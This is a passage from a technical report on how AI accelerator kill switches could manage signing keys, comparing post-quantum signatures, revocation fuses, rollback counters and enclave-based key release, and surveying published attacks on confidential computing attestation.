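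In a forum post, Mike Ounsworth proposed calling this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later". In *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) applies the term to devices whose manufacturers choose the trusted keys at the factory and can't update them afterward.

### Official migration dates

Based on the production times in the previous section, a chip whose design is finalized in 2027 would go on sale in 2028 and stay in production until about mid-2032. If the last chips worked for six to eight years, they would run until some time between 2038 and 2040.

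Every American deadline for abandoning RSA and elliptic-curve signatures falls before then. From 2027, all new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Under the Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy*, the department's systems must support such algorithms by the end of 2030 and use them by the end of 2031. For civilian agencies, White House budget director Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, sets deadlines of 2031 for signatures on the most important systems and 2035 for everything else. Vought writes that a quantum computer able to break current keys may arrive in the coming decade.

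NIST, the US standards agency, had planned to disallow the old algorithms in federal systems after 2035. On December 3, 2026, it said it was working on a faster timetable, according to Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys*, an opinion piece. The day before, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their shift to post-quantum algorithms. It mentioned hardware roots of trust, whose algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

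These rules bind government buyers rather than chip makers in general, but an accelerator that relied on RSA alone would be unacceptable for new national security purchases from the day it went on sale.

### AI cryptanalysis in autumn 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with academic researchers, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, a key size already retired. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, describes both. One concerns padding, the fixed data a signer adds to a message to make forgery harder. Padding no longer helps if an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. The new attack is 1,600 times better than the best earlier one and does not require finding the private key.

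The article reports no threat to keys of 2,048 bits or more. Attackers can influence what a license issuer signs by submitting their own nonces. But if the issuer signs a 256-bit hash with a 3,072-bit key, the hash fills only a twelfth of the block, and attackers can't freely choose the hash.

The other weakness makes it easier to factor many keys of the same size together. Each additional 1,024-bit key takes 30 times less work than before. If each batch of chips has its own key to limit the damage, every key should therefore be strong enough on its own to resist factoring.

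A more worrying but much less specific announcement came on December 5, 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used online. The flaws are mathematical, not programming mistakes that an update could correct. The companies haven't published their methods. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography (schemes designed to resist quantum computers) by the first half of 2027. They say NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the flaws, which suggests the problem lies in older schemes such as RSA or elliptic curves.

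Nobody has announced a break of 2,048-bit RSA. The NSA and two other government bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. That is somewhat reassuring for laptop owners, who can install new software next year. But a chip designer in 2027 has to choose a signature scheme that will last until 2040, without knowing which algorithms are affected or how badly. It would be reckless to burn in RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme as the only protection.

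### Signatures that should survive

The security of ML-DSA, NIST's general-purpose post-quantum signature, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its lattices have extra structure that makes the scheme more efficient but might help an attacker.

Hash-based signatures rely only on a secure hash function. Before signing a 256-bit hash, the issuer picks two secret random numbers for each bit and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, it reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is zero or one. The chip hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published hashes. A forger would have to find numbers that produce the published hashes, which isn't practical even with the best known quantum attacks. But the issuer can use each set of numbers only once, because a second signature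 would reveal more of them, and combining the two signatures would make forgery easier.

A Merkle tree can join a million of these one-time sets into a single root, which becomes the public key. LMS and XMSS are compact versions of this idea. They are called stateful because the signer must track which sets it has used. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, but its signatures are much larger.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Relies on |
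|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072-bit RSA | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | Factoring |
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Elliptic curves |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA, 256-bit level, small version | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | A hash function |
| LMS, 192-bit hashes, about a million signatures | 48 bytes | 1,140 bytes | A hash function and careful record-keeping |

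Confidence in structured lattices fell slightly in 2026. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that beats earlier attacks on them, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. A panel of independent cryptographers calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't come close to breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA with this algorithm, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. Anthropic still said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had dropped, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

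HAWK, a different lattice signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review for NIST before Anthropic's Mythos model took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved its key strength, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. HAWK's designers withdrew it in July 2026.

LMS looks like the best choice for a key that nobody can replace, provided the issuer signs rarely. Stern's (2026) slides on the NSA's approved algorithms list LMS or XMSS for signing firmware and ML-DSA-87 for general use. Neither a model issuer that signs a dozen files a year nor a license issuer that signs a Merkle root twice a day would ever run out of one-time sets. Signing each of the trillions of licenses separately would need a much larger arrangement of trees.

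The record-keeping makes custody harder. If the issuer restores an old backup, it may reuse a one-time set without noticing. NIST's standard for these schemes therefore forbids copying the private key out of its hardware security module. The issuer has to divide the one-time sets among several modules in advance. Hash-based keys are also harder to share between holders, because they lack the simple algebra that let two holders of a toy RSA key sign by multiplying their results. The chip could instead require signatures from several separate keys.

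Petrie gives no gate count for a quantum-resistant block. A circuit for LMS would consist mostly of a hash function and could process the signature a few bytes at a time. ML-DSA needs more arithmetic and memory. At six transistors per bit, storing one ML-DSA-87 signature would take about 222,000 transistors, more than five times as many as Petrie's entire security block. Across 10,000 blocks, that storage would use nearly 3% of an H100's transistors, though a clever design could store less.

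### Burning in a hash, or requiring two signatures

If the fuses store a hash of the public key, a large key takes up no more room than a small one. An ML-DSA-87 key is 20,736 bits long, but its hash fits in the 384 bits that Caliptra reserves. An LMS key is already 384 bits long, so hashing it would save no space.

Storing a hash of the public key on the chip, instead of the key itself, still leaves the signature algorithm fixed, because the circuit or permanent code that checks signatures can't be changed. The hash also hides the public key only until the first signature is sent, since the chip needs the full key to check that signature. After that, an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could use the public key to forge signatures.

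Designers can hedge by requiring two signatures that rely on different mathematics, such as ECDSA and LMS. Both must be valid, because if either were enough, an attacker would only need to break the weaker scheme. If each scheme had a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The second signature also helps against theft, but only if the issuer keeps the two private keys in different places.

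A chip that requires signatures from both the old and new schemes needs two checking circuits, and losing either private key would lock out lawful owners. Vought calls this combination an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" for government systems. Agencies can drop the old scheme once they trust the new one, but a chip has to keep both for as long as it is in use.

Petrie gets a similar effect by giving different blocks different algorithms, at least some of them quantum-resistant. An attacker who broke ECDSA would unlock only the ECDSA blocks, so the chip would still not calculate correctly.

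### Blocks without public keys

Petrie's shared-secret blocks use 256-bit keys with AES, a standard cipher. Żarski and colleagues estimate that the best quantum attack on such keys would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which have to run largely one after another.

In exchange, the issuer has to keep a copy of every secret. If 1,000 of the 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips were of this kind, the list of secrets would take up 32 GB, small enough to smuggle out on a memory card. The factory that writes the secrets could copy them too. The issuer would also need to know which chip each license was for, which Petrie's main design doesn't require.

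Still, 1,000 such blocks could be a useful second line of defense. If an attacker broke the public-key blocks and then had to edit the others at $1,000 each, the edits would cost up to $1 million per chip, over 30 times the price of an H100.

The blocks that use no cryptography don't depend on any mathematical assumption, but each license exposes part of the secret, so they can safely accept only a limited number. Petrie therefore suggests monthly licenses and allows for about 100 in five years, 60 for the months and 40 for restarts. A chip that ran for 12 years would need at least 144. Allowing for positions exposed more than once, that would reveal about half of the secret, enough for the guessing attack described earlier.

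## Can a burned-in key be revoked or replaced?

Nobody can rewrite a burned-in key, but a chip maker can burn in several keys and add a way to retire each one. If one leaks, the issuer switches to a spare. This works for chips whose owners install the update that retires the leaked key. A stolen chip that stays offline never receives the update, so it keeps accepting that key.

### Spare keys and the fuses that retire them

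In the simplest arrangement, each key has its own fuse, and the chip accepts the key until that fuse is blown.

Some AI chips can already revoke burned-in keys. NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* describes this feature for two generations of the company's Jetson computers. The Orin holds three public keys and can retire two of them, while the newer Thor holds 16 and can retire 15.

Caliptra, the open-source security block, is closer to what a data center accelerator would need. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project, and its specification covers any device in a cloud server. But the specification doesn't list the products that contain Caliptra, so it shows what an accelerator could do but not whether any on sale can do it.

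In revision 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the manufacturer chooses four ECDSA keys, plus either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. The manufacturer lists the hashes of all these keys and burns only a hash of the list into the chip. Each firmware file comes with the list and the two keys that signed it, one of each kind. The chip checks the list against the burned-in hash, confirms that both keys are on the list, and reads the fuses to confirm that neither key has been retired, before checking the signatures.

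CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a larger version with 16 slots for lists of public keys, enough for 64 ECDSA keys and 512 LMS keys. The factory fills the slots, and keys can be retired later, in the customer's data center, by blowing fuses. Any replacement must be a key the chip already holds. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes the same limit for devices without a network connection.

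The issuer therefore has to create the spare private keys before it sells the chips, and guard all of them for as long as the chips last. This adds risk, because a Jetson Orin accepts any key that nobody has retired, and a Caliptra firmware file indicates which keys to use. Suppose each key independently has a 1% chance of leaking each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with one key, 26% with three and 80% with 16. The last figure is probably too high, since a spare that has never left its vault should be safer than a key in regular use. But each spare still gives a thief with an offline chip another key that might leak.

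Revoking keys is also awkward in Petrie's design, which has thousands of security blocks. If each of 10,000 blocks had its own fuses for four keys, the chip would need 40,000 fuse bits, far more than the tens or hundreds that Petrie guesses a chip might have spare. All the blocks could instead read one central set of fuses, but an attacker could then undo a revocation by tampering with a single place on the chip.

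### When the last key leaks

Manufacturers differ on what happens when the spare keys run out. NVIDIA's Jetson chips never allow the last key to be revoked. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a set of Open Compute Project rules for data center hardware, makes keeping the last key a general requirement. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes Versal chips that hold three main keys and no longer start once all three are revoked.

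For an ordinary server, a leaked key is usually better than a machine that no longer works, but the choice is harder for a kill switch. If the last key can't be retired, a leak of that key permanently unlocks the whole fleet. If it can be retired, the issuer has to choose after a leak between leaving the chips unlocked and disabling every customer's hardware. Neither rule affects a stolen chip that is already offline.

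### Burned-in keys that approve other keys

Kelly recommends that burned-in keys sign only other keys, which then sign the firmware. Boot Guard's two levels of keys work like this. The private key that matches the burned-in key can stay in a disconnected hardware security module, because the issuer needs it only to approve a replacement for a firmware-signing key. This arrangement also makes the firmware-signing keys easy to replace. A Versal chip can survive the loss of only two main keys, but it can retire the secondary key 255 times.

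A license issuer could use its burned-in key once a month to approve a new license key, and use that license key for daily requests. If a license key leaked, the issuer would approve another, but making the old approval lapse would be difficult. An expiry date would again need a clock that a thief can't change.

A nonce would also work. The chip would generate one, and the issuer would use the main private key to sign a message containing both the nonce and the current license key. After a month's worth of operations, the chip would discard that approval and generate a new nonce. A Merkle tree would let one signature cover the whole fleet. However, if a restart wiped the approval, the chip would have to wait for the next signing round. Daily rounds might make the wait tolerable, but staff would then have to take the main private key, which is the most valuable one, out of its safe every day.

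### Counters that reject older versions

Retiring keys doesn't deal with old firmware that the issuer signed properly and later found to be flawed. Caliptra blocks such firmware with the kind of rollback protection described earlier, using version counters stored in fuses.

The main counter has 128 fuse bits. If each increase uses one bit, raising the counter every month would use them up in ten years and eight months, though CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to raise it sparingly.

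Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the version check off, for manufacturers that prevent rollback in some other way. A kill switch should leave this fuse out, because a thief who blew it could install any flawed version the issuer had ever signed. The counter doesn't protect against a leaked key, since someone with the key can put any version number in a forged file.

### A leak from discovery to revocation

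Suppose an accelerator stores four pairs of keys as Caliptra does, numbered 0 to 3, and uses them to check both firmware and licenses. In June 2030 the issuer discovers that someone has published both private keys of pair 0.

The issuer takes the private keys of pair 1 out of their vault and signs a firmware update with them. The chips accept it immediately because pair 1 has been on their list since manufacture. The update also orders the chips to retire pair 0, but they shouldn't do so at once. Kelly recommends first starting to use the new key and updating any backup copies of the firmware. Jetson Thor, for example, keeps two copies of its start-up software and won't retire a key that either copy still needs. The owner has to update one copy, restart from it, and then update the other.

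Once both copies use pair 1, the chip blows the fuses for pair 0. The four-bit record for each kind of key changes from 0000 to 0001. From then on, the chip rejects anything signed with pair 0, including the issuer's old licenses.

A chip accepts the leaked keys until it blows those fuses. If customers take until the end of September to install the update, some honest customers' chips are exposed for about four months, plus however long the leak went unnoticed.

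### Who can order a revocation

These steps work only if the issuer can do something that the thief can't. Suppose any properly signed update could make the chip blow fuses. The thief could then use pair 0 to sign an update that retired pairs 1, 2 and 3. Any chip that installed it would trust only the stolen keys, and the issuer could never regain control of that chip.

Jetson Thor partly prevents someone with a stolen key from retiring the other keys. If the manufacturer has turned on the chip's revocation policy, an update can retire only keys with lower numbers than the one in use. Someone who stole key 0 couldn't retire key 1, but someone who stole a higher-numbered key could retire every key below it.

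CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* requires some form of authorization before a fuse is blown in the field, but leaves the design to the chip maker. It suggests two approaches. The chip could accept commands only from a trusted component, or it could check each command cryptographically, for example against a certificate loaded at start-up. The first approach fails if the leaked key can sign firmware for the trusted component, and the second fails if it can approve a new certificate.

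It would be safer to burn in a separate revocation key that can retire other keys but can't approve anything. A thief could use it to disable chips but not to unlock them. The issuer would use it only a few times, so a different organization could keep it in a different building. The revocation key could also be a set of secret random numbers instead of a signing key. The factory would burn in the hash of one number for each key slot, and whoever held that number could retire the slot on every chip by publishing it.

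Kelly's rules conflict with a kill switch on one point. Under these rules, manufacturers must not keep master unlock keys, and customers should be able to replace the manufacturer's keys with their own. This protects a cloud company from its suppliers. But if the owner of an accelerator could replace the license issuer's key, the lock wouldn't restrain a smuggler who bought the chip.

Kelly also allows chips to require two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the customer, and Caliptra can do this for firmware. If the factory burned in a hash of the customer's key before shipping, cargo thieves would need that customer's private key as well as the leaked one. A kill switch could apply the same rule to licenses. This would help against theft but not diversion, because a smuggler who orders the chips is the customer and holds the second key.

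### Chips stolen before and after the leak

Suppose thieves steal one of these accelerators from a data center in March 2029 and another in March 2031. The leak happens in June 2030, and honest operators have blown the fuses on their chips by the end of that September.

The accelerator stolen in 2031 has already retired pair 0, so forged licenses don't work on it. The fuses in the one stolen in 2029 are still intact. It stops working soon after the theft, when its last license runs out. In June 2030 the thieves download the leaked keys, sign a new license, and start it again. They can keep doing this as long as the hardware lasts.

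Short licenses don't protect against leaked keys, because anyone who has the keys can sign new licenses. The chip also has to stop accepting each license key after a set time. For example, each license key could need a one-month certificate that the chip checks against its burned-in public key.

| Design | Stolen March 2029 | Stolen March 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| One burned-in key that signs licenses | Usable from June 2030 | Usable |
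| Several burned-in keys with revocation fuses | Usable from June 2030 | Locked |
| Burned-in key that approves license keys for a month | Locked | Locked |

The last row assumes that only a license key leaked. If the private key matching the burned-in public key leaked, the thieves could approve their own license keys, and the result would be the same as in the first row.

A chip that hasn't received the update will still accept a leaked key, regardless of when the chip was stolen. An accelerator made in May 2030 might still be in its box in March 2031, with all its fuses intact. Since most reported thefts are of shipments, the manufacturer would have to unpack its unsold stock and retire the leaked keys before sending anything out. Customers could also refuse the update and use forged licenses. The issuer might notice that they had stopped requesting genuine ones, but it couldn't turn off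 their chips.

### Secure Boot and PKfail

Personal computers offer the largest test of key replacement. Their Secure Boot system, which checks the software that starts the operating system, stores its keys in rewritable memory. The computer's manufacturer controls a platform key, which authorizes changes to a second set of keys. Those keys authorize changes to two lists, one of trusted signers and programs and one of blocked ones.

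Most PCs trust certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. These began to expire in June 2026, with the last due to do so in October. Microsoft prepared replacements in 2023, but replacing the second-level key also requires a signature from each manufacturer's platform key, which a manufacturer that had closed or lost its private key couldn't provide. Microsoft said that PCs without the new certificates would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would miss new protections for the start-up process. PC firmware generally ignores the expiry dates, which is convenient for owners, but a kill switch that did the same would let a stolen chip use an expired key indefinitely.

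The platform key itself can also be insecure. The "DO NOT TRUST" key from GitHub was one of several test platform keys found in computers on sale, a flaw Binarly named PKfail. Matrosov and Pagani examined 80,000 firmware files from more than ten years and found keys not meant for production in 10% of them. One test key appeared in 483 products, in firmware dating from January 2015 to March 2024, so manufacturers had evidently not replaced it in nine years.

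PKfail is easier to fix than the Boot Guard leaks, because a firmware update can replace a platform key. By October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware among that year's releases. This shows that manufacturers changed their habits after the publicity, but owners of older computers may not have installed the fix.

One organization's revocations can also be left out of another's list. In July 2024 Microsoft blocked some start-up programs that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot, but the UEFI Forum, which maintained the shared list of blocked programs, didn't include the change. Matrosov and Pagani report that devices relying on the Forum's list went without the update for about six months, although the weakness was public.

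### Chromecast and the internet's root key

Enforcing an expiry date can lock out honest owners. On March 9, 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, stopped working for many people because a certificate that apps used to confirm the devices were genuine had expired after ten years. Google began releasing a fix within days, but people who had reset their devices in the meantime also needed an update to the setup app.

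Google could repair the Chromecasts because they still accepted updates and their owners wanted them to work. If an accelerator's only approved key expired before a replacement arrived, the chip might be unable to accept the update that would fix it. An issuer that uses expiring keys therefore has to overlap them, so that each chip receives the next key well before the current one expires.

When ICANN replaced the key at the top of the domain name system, it signed the new key with the old one and published it in July 2017. Software that checks the system's signatures could adopt the new key automatically after seeing it for 30 days. If the old key is stolen, this waiting period gives the real owner time to notice a false replacement and object.

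ICANN had planned to switch keys in October 2017 but postponed for a year after finding that a significant number of systems weren't ready. It made the switch in October 2018 with few reported problems. ICANN published the next key in January 2025 and scheduled the switch to it for October 11, 2026.

Software had 15 and 21 months to adopt the new key in the two changes, and ICANN was not responding to a known theft either time. An issuer whose key had leaked would have to move much faster, since every chip would accept forged approvals until its owner installed the update.

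## How do rotatable keys in secure enclaves compare?

An issuer that doesn't want to depend on one permanent key could keep its working keys in a secure enclave and replace them when necessary. There are two quite different ways to do this. In a replaceable-key design, the enclave stores the public key used to check models, and the issuer can change it. In a key-release design, the developer encrypts the model's weights, and a server sends the decryption key only to chips that prove they are genuine and running approved software.

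Like a burned-in key, a replaceable key limits what a chip can run, while a key-release design limits where a model can run. NVIDIA already sells the technology for key release, but no accelerator on sale appears to have a replaceable key for checking models.

### Replacing the public key

Suppose an accelerator's enclave has rewritable memory that the rest of the machine can't access. At the factory, the manufacturer stores the issuer's public key in this memory and labels it version 1. The manufacturer also burns in a different public key, the update key, which is used only to approve changes. When someone loads a model, the enclave hashes the weights and checks the signature against version 1.

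If the private key for version 1 leaks, the issuer makes a new key pair and writes a message containing the new public key and the version number 2. The holder of the private update key signs the message. The enclave checks that signature, confirms that 2 is higher than 1, and overwrites the old public key. It now rejects anything signed with the leaked key, so the issuer has to sign every approved model again.

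Unlike the private keys for burned-in spares, the issuer creates the new private key only when it is needed, so nobody can have stolen it earlier. The chip also never runs out of replacements. If the checking code is in firmware, an update could change the signature scheme. An update can't change the scheme used for the update key itself, though, so a hash-based scheme such as LMS would suit that key best.

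The closest published proposal is the Guarantee Processor, which would sit in the path of an accelerator's data. In Petrie and Aarne's design, it would accept new rules only after enough members of a preset group had approved them. Different kinds of change could need different approvers, and an update could change who approves later updates. Being able to change the approvers would help if one of the approving organizations closed, but it would also let a group that briefly controlled enough votes shut the others out permanently.

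Rewritable memory, unlike fuses, can be restored to its earlier contents. A thief who did this would bring back the leaked key, so the enclave also needs a version counter that only goes up. A stolen chip that stays offline also never receives the replacement key.

### Releasing a decryption key

Confidential computing means running a program so that the computer's owner can't read or alter it. NVIDIA has offered this on its data center GPUs since the H100 generation but publishes few details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the H100's design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

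Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model in someone else's data center. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them there, and keeps the decryption key on its own server. Before releasing the key, the server must verify that the data center's GPU is genuine.

The proof starts at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU's fuses and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A kill switch's burned-in key, by contrast, is public and can be the same in every chip.

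When the data center turns on confidential mode and restarts the GPU, the chip checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then combines the secret in its fuses with hashes of that firmware to produce an attestation key pair, so different firmware gives a different pair. The chip uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key. It uses the new private key to sign a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. This signed report, called an attestation, identifies the chip and the software it runs.

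A verifier program follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, then downloads a list of approved hashes and compares them with the report.

The GPU needs a processor feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, that encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer, running inside a real one). The processor produces its own attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's service checks both attestations together, and the developer can then send the decryption key to the protected virtual machine. This usually happens once, at startup.

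The weights then travel to the GPU under temporary encryption keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers the generation after the H100's, explains that multi-GPU systems also encrypt the links between GPUs. But a GPU can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights sit unencrypted in its memory, behind a barrier that blocks access from the rest of the machine. Gu and colleagues found some leaks around that barrier, such as unencrypted details about commands sent to the GPU, but didn't report extracting any weights.

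The protection reduces speed only slightly. NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion weights on its Blackwell Ultra GPUs and measured a 1% to 7.5% drop in output per GPU, depending on the workload.

Keys can be released without involving the main processor. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it accepts encrypted models directly and trusts nothing else in the server. The slowdown was under 1% in the two cases they highlight. This leaves fewer parts for an attacker to target, which matters because the best-documented attacks on confidential computing have been against the main processor.

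### A protected model on an unlocked chip

Withholding a decryption key doesn't stop the chip from running other models. On the H100, whoever controls the machine can switch off confidential mode and restart the GPU, which then works normally but without attestation. A thief couldn't get the developer's secret model but could run an open one or sell the GPU at full price.

Leaving the mode on wouldn't help either, because it protects whatever the user runs, even if the user is a thief running a forbidden model.

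Key release would work as a kill switch only if the chip refused every model that didn't come with a key from the issuer's server. Encryption alone can't enforce this, because a thief could encrypt a model and supply the key. The chip would need some way to recognize the issuer. The simplest is to check a signature against a stored public key, but then the design again needs a key that the thief can't replace.

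Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration of what key release can control. The institute and the startup Mithril Security imagined a "custodian" leasing a valuable model to a borrower it didn't trust. The model ran on the borrower's machine inside SGX, an older type of Intel enclave that protects part of a program, so the borrower couldn't read the weights. The enclave reported how much the borrower used the model, and the custodian could shut the model down.

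This off-switch stops the leased model, but the borrower's processor can still do other work. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledged that the demonstration wasn't ready for deployment, partly because it ran on ordinary Intel processors and some hardware attacks still needed fixes. Intel has since decided to drop SGX in favor of TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. A custodian planning to lease models beyond then would have to move to a different enclave.

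*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, by Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, tests two ways to lock a model to hardware without a key server. "Hard locking" scrambles the weights with a key derived from physical quirks of one machine. "Soft locking" trains the model to work well only with a particular number format or a particular way of leaving out weights, so it performs badly on hardware set up differently.

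A hard lock's strength depends on the quirk it uses. Timing a GPU on a set of operations gave fewer than 20 bits of randomness, or at most about a million possibilities. For a small image-recognition model, trying them all would take about 16 days on the researchers' figures, and a hundred machines could do it in four hours. The pattern in which memory cells settle at power-on gives more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, but GPU firmware doesn't currently let developers use it.

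Soft locking needs no secret. One model scored 94% in its approved configuration and 10% in another, no better than guessing among the test's ten categories. However, hardware can imitate the approved configuration. Clifford and colleagues found that doing so roughly halved a language model's speed, which a thief with free accelerators might well accept. Retraining the model to remove the lock took about as much computation as the original training. Like key release, both methods protect the model but leave the chip unlocked.

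### Keys that can change and keys that can't

Much of a key-release system can change after the chips are sold. The developer can encrypt each version of a model with a new key and choose which chips may receive that key. The developer can also stop accepting a firmware version found to be flawed. NVIDIA can revoke an individual GPU's certificate, and each new firmware version gives the GPU a new attestation key.

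Most of these changes happen on a server, which is an advantage over revocation fuses. Keeping a stolen chip offline doesn't get around a new server policy, because an offline chip gets no decryption key.

Weights that the server has already released are harder to take back. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends treating each release as a lease, which expires when new evidence no longer matches the approved state. The enclave then has to delete the weights, or at least stop using them, without an instruction from the server, so the lease is in effect a dead man's switch for one model. Microsoft also warns that operators can't rely on live revocation for machines without a connection, so each lease needs a time limit that the enclave can enforce by itself.

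Changing the decryption key can't undo a leak. Someone with the old encrypted file and the old key can still recover the weights.

NVIDIA can't change the identity key in a GPU's fuses. If someone extracts it, NVIDIA can revoke the key's certificate, but that GPU can never again prove it is genuine. The check on the first piece of firmware and the signing keys it accepts are also permanent.

The root certificate at the top of the chain is slightly different, since the verifier keeps its own copy and could install a new one. But NVIDIA would then have to issue new certificates for GPUs it had already sold, and every developer's verifier would have to stop trusting the old root. Until then, anyone with the root's private key could create certificates for GPUs that don't exist and ask for the keys to real models.

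Both enclave designs therefore still depend on a permanent key, but it sits a level above the key that signs licenses. A burned-in license key might have to sign constantly, whereas an update key or root key signs only when something below it changes. For example, a key that approved one change a month for 13.5 years would make only 162 signatures, so it could stay offline between uses.

### Attestation keys taken from working servers

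Key release relies on secrets inside machines that other people own. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract those secrets or make the server produce false attestations.

Two attacks in autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. Intel confirmed that the methods could expose SGX attestation keys. KU Leuven (2025), which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, pointed out that data center maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

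That October, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this work to servers with current memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with every security update and the highest trust rating. With one of these keys, they could sign a statement that any program was running under Intel's protection, even if it wasn't. They also recovered a signing key from a program running under AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of its server processors.

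The researchers passed NVIDIA's check without extracting the secret in the GPU's fuses. NVIDIA's system also depends on the main processor's attestation, which they could now forge. They combined a forged processor attestation with a genuine GPU attestation borrowed from another computer, and ran the work with no protection.

A developer's server that accepted such a combination would send its decryption key to an unprotected machine, whose owner could then copy the weights. One extraction could be enough, because the copied weights would run on any accelerator. If a developer releases a model to 10,000 servers, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an undetected extraction, the chance of at least one such extraction is about 10% a year. Adding customers raises the risk to the model, even if the developer guards its own keys perfectly.

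The manufacturers say their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its view that these attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fixes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it couldn't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

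In September 2026, researchers from four institutions, including Google, published another attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that affected servers can detect whether data in memory is encrypted but not whether it is current. With $159 worth of parts and one brief visit to the server, the researchers made an unapproved virtual machine pass Intel's attestation as an approved one. The effect on AMD's processors was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies again said the attack was outside their threat models.

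Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack called Fabricked, in which a dishonest cloud company could forge AMD's attestation reports using software alone, without physical access to the machine. A different weakness lets an attacker redirect a connection after attestation has succeeded. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection it was meant to protect, and none prevented this. A key server with this flaw could check an honest machine and then send the decryption key to a dishonest one.

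The manufacturers can reasonably exclude physical attacks when the customer is a company renting space in a data center it trusts, but that doesn't help against a thief, who can work on the server for as long as necessary. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by a security practitioner, argues that cloud enclaves can support narrow claims about what software is running but can't stop a determined operator who has the hardware.

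After TEE.fail, some services began checking that a server was in a known, secure data center. Chuang and colleagues suggest going further and giving secrets only to individually listed processors. This list would work well against ordinary theft, since the developer could remove a stolen server from it the same day. It wouldn't help against an insider who extracted a key and put the server back.

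A burned-in public key isn't vulnerable to any of this, because the chip contains no secret.

### The designs side by side

This table assumes that chips using licenses follow Petrie's 2025 design, that the replaceable-key enclave protects its stored key with its own secret, and that every chip's physical defenses hold except where noted.

| Event | Burned-in key, model check only | Burned-in key with licenses | Enclave with replaceable public key | Enclave with key release |
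|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stolen and kept offline | Runs any signed model | Stops | Runs models signed with the last stored key | Runs any unencrypted model |
| Issuer's key leaked | Every chip unlocked for good | Every chip unlocked for good | Updated chips safe, offline chips unlocked | Affected models exposed, chips were never locked |
| One device key extracted | No such key | No such key | That chip unlocked | Models released to that chip exposed, possibly many |
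| Server unavailable | No effect on signed models | Chips stop when licenses run out | Models run, but keys can't change | Protected models stop at the next restart or lease renewal |
| Salvage years later | Runs any signed model | Useless without the issuer or its key | Runs models signed with the last stored key | Runs any unencrypted model |
| Weights already copied in the clear | Run if signed | Run on licensed chips | Run if signed with the current key | Run on any chip |

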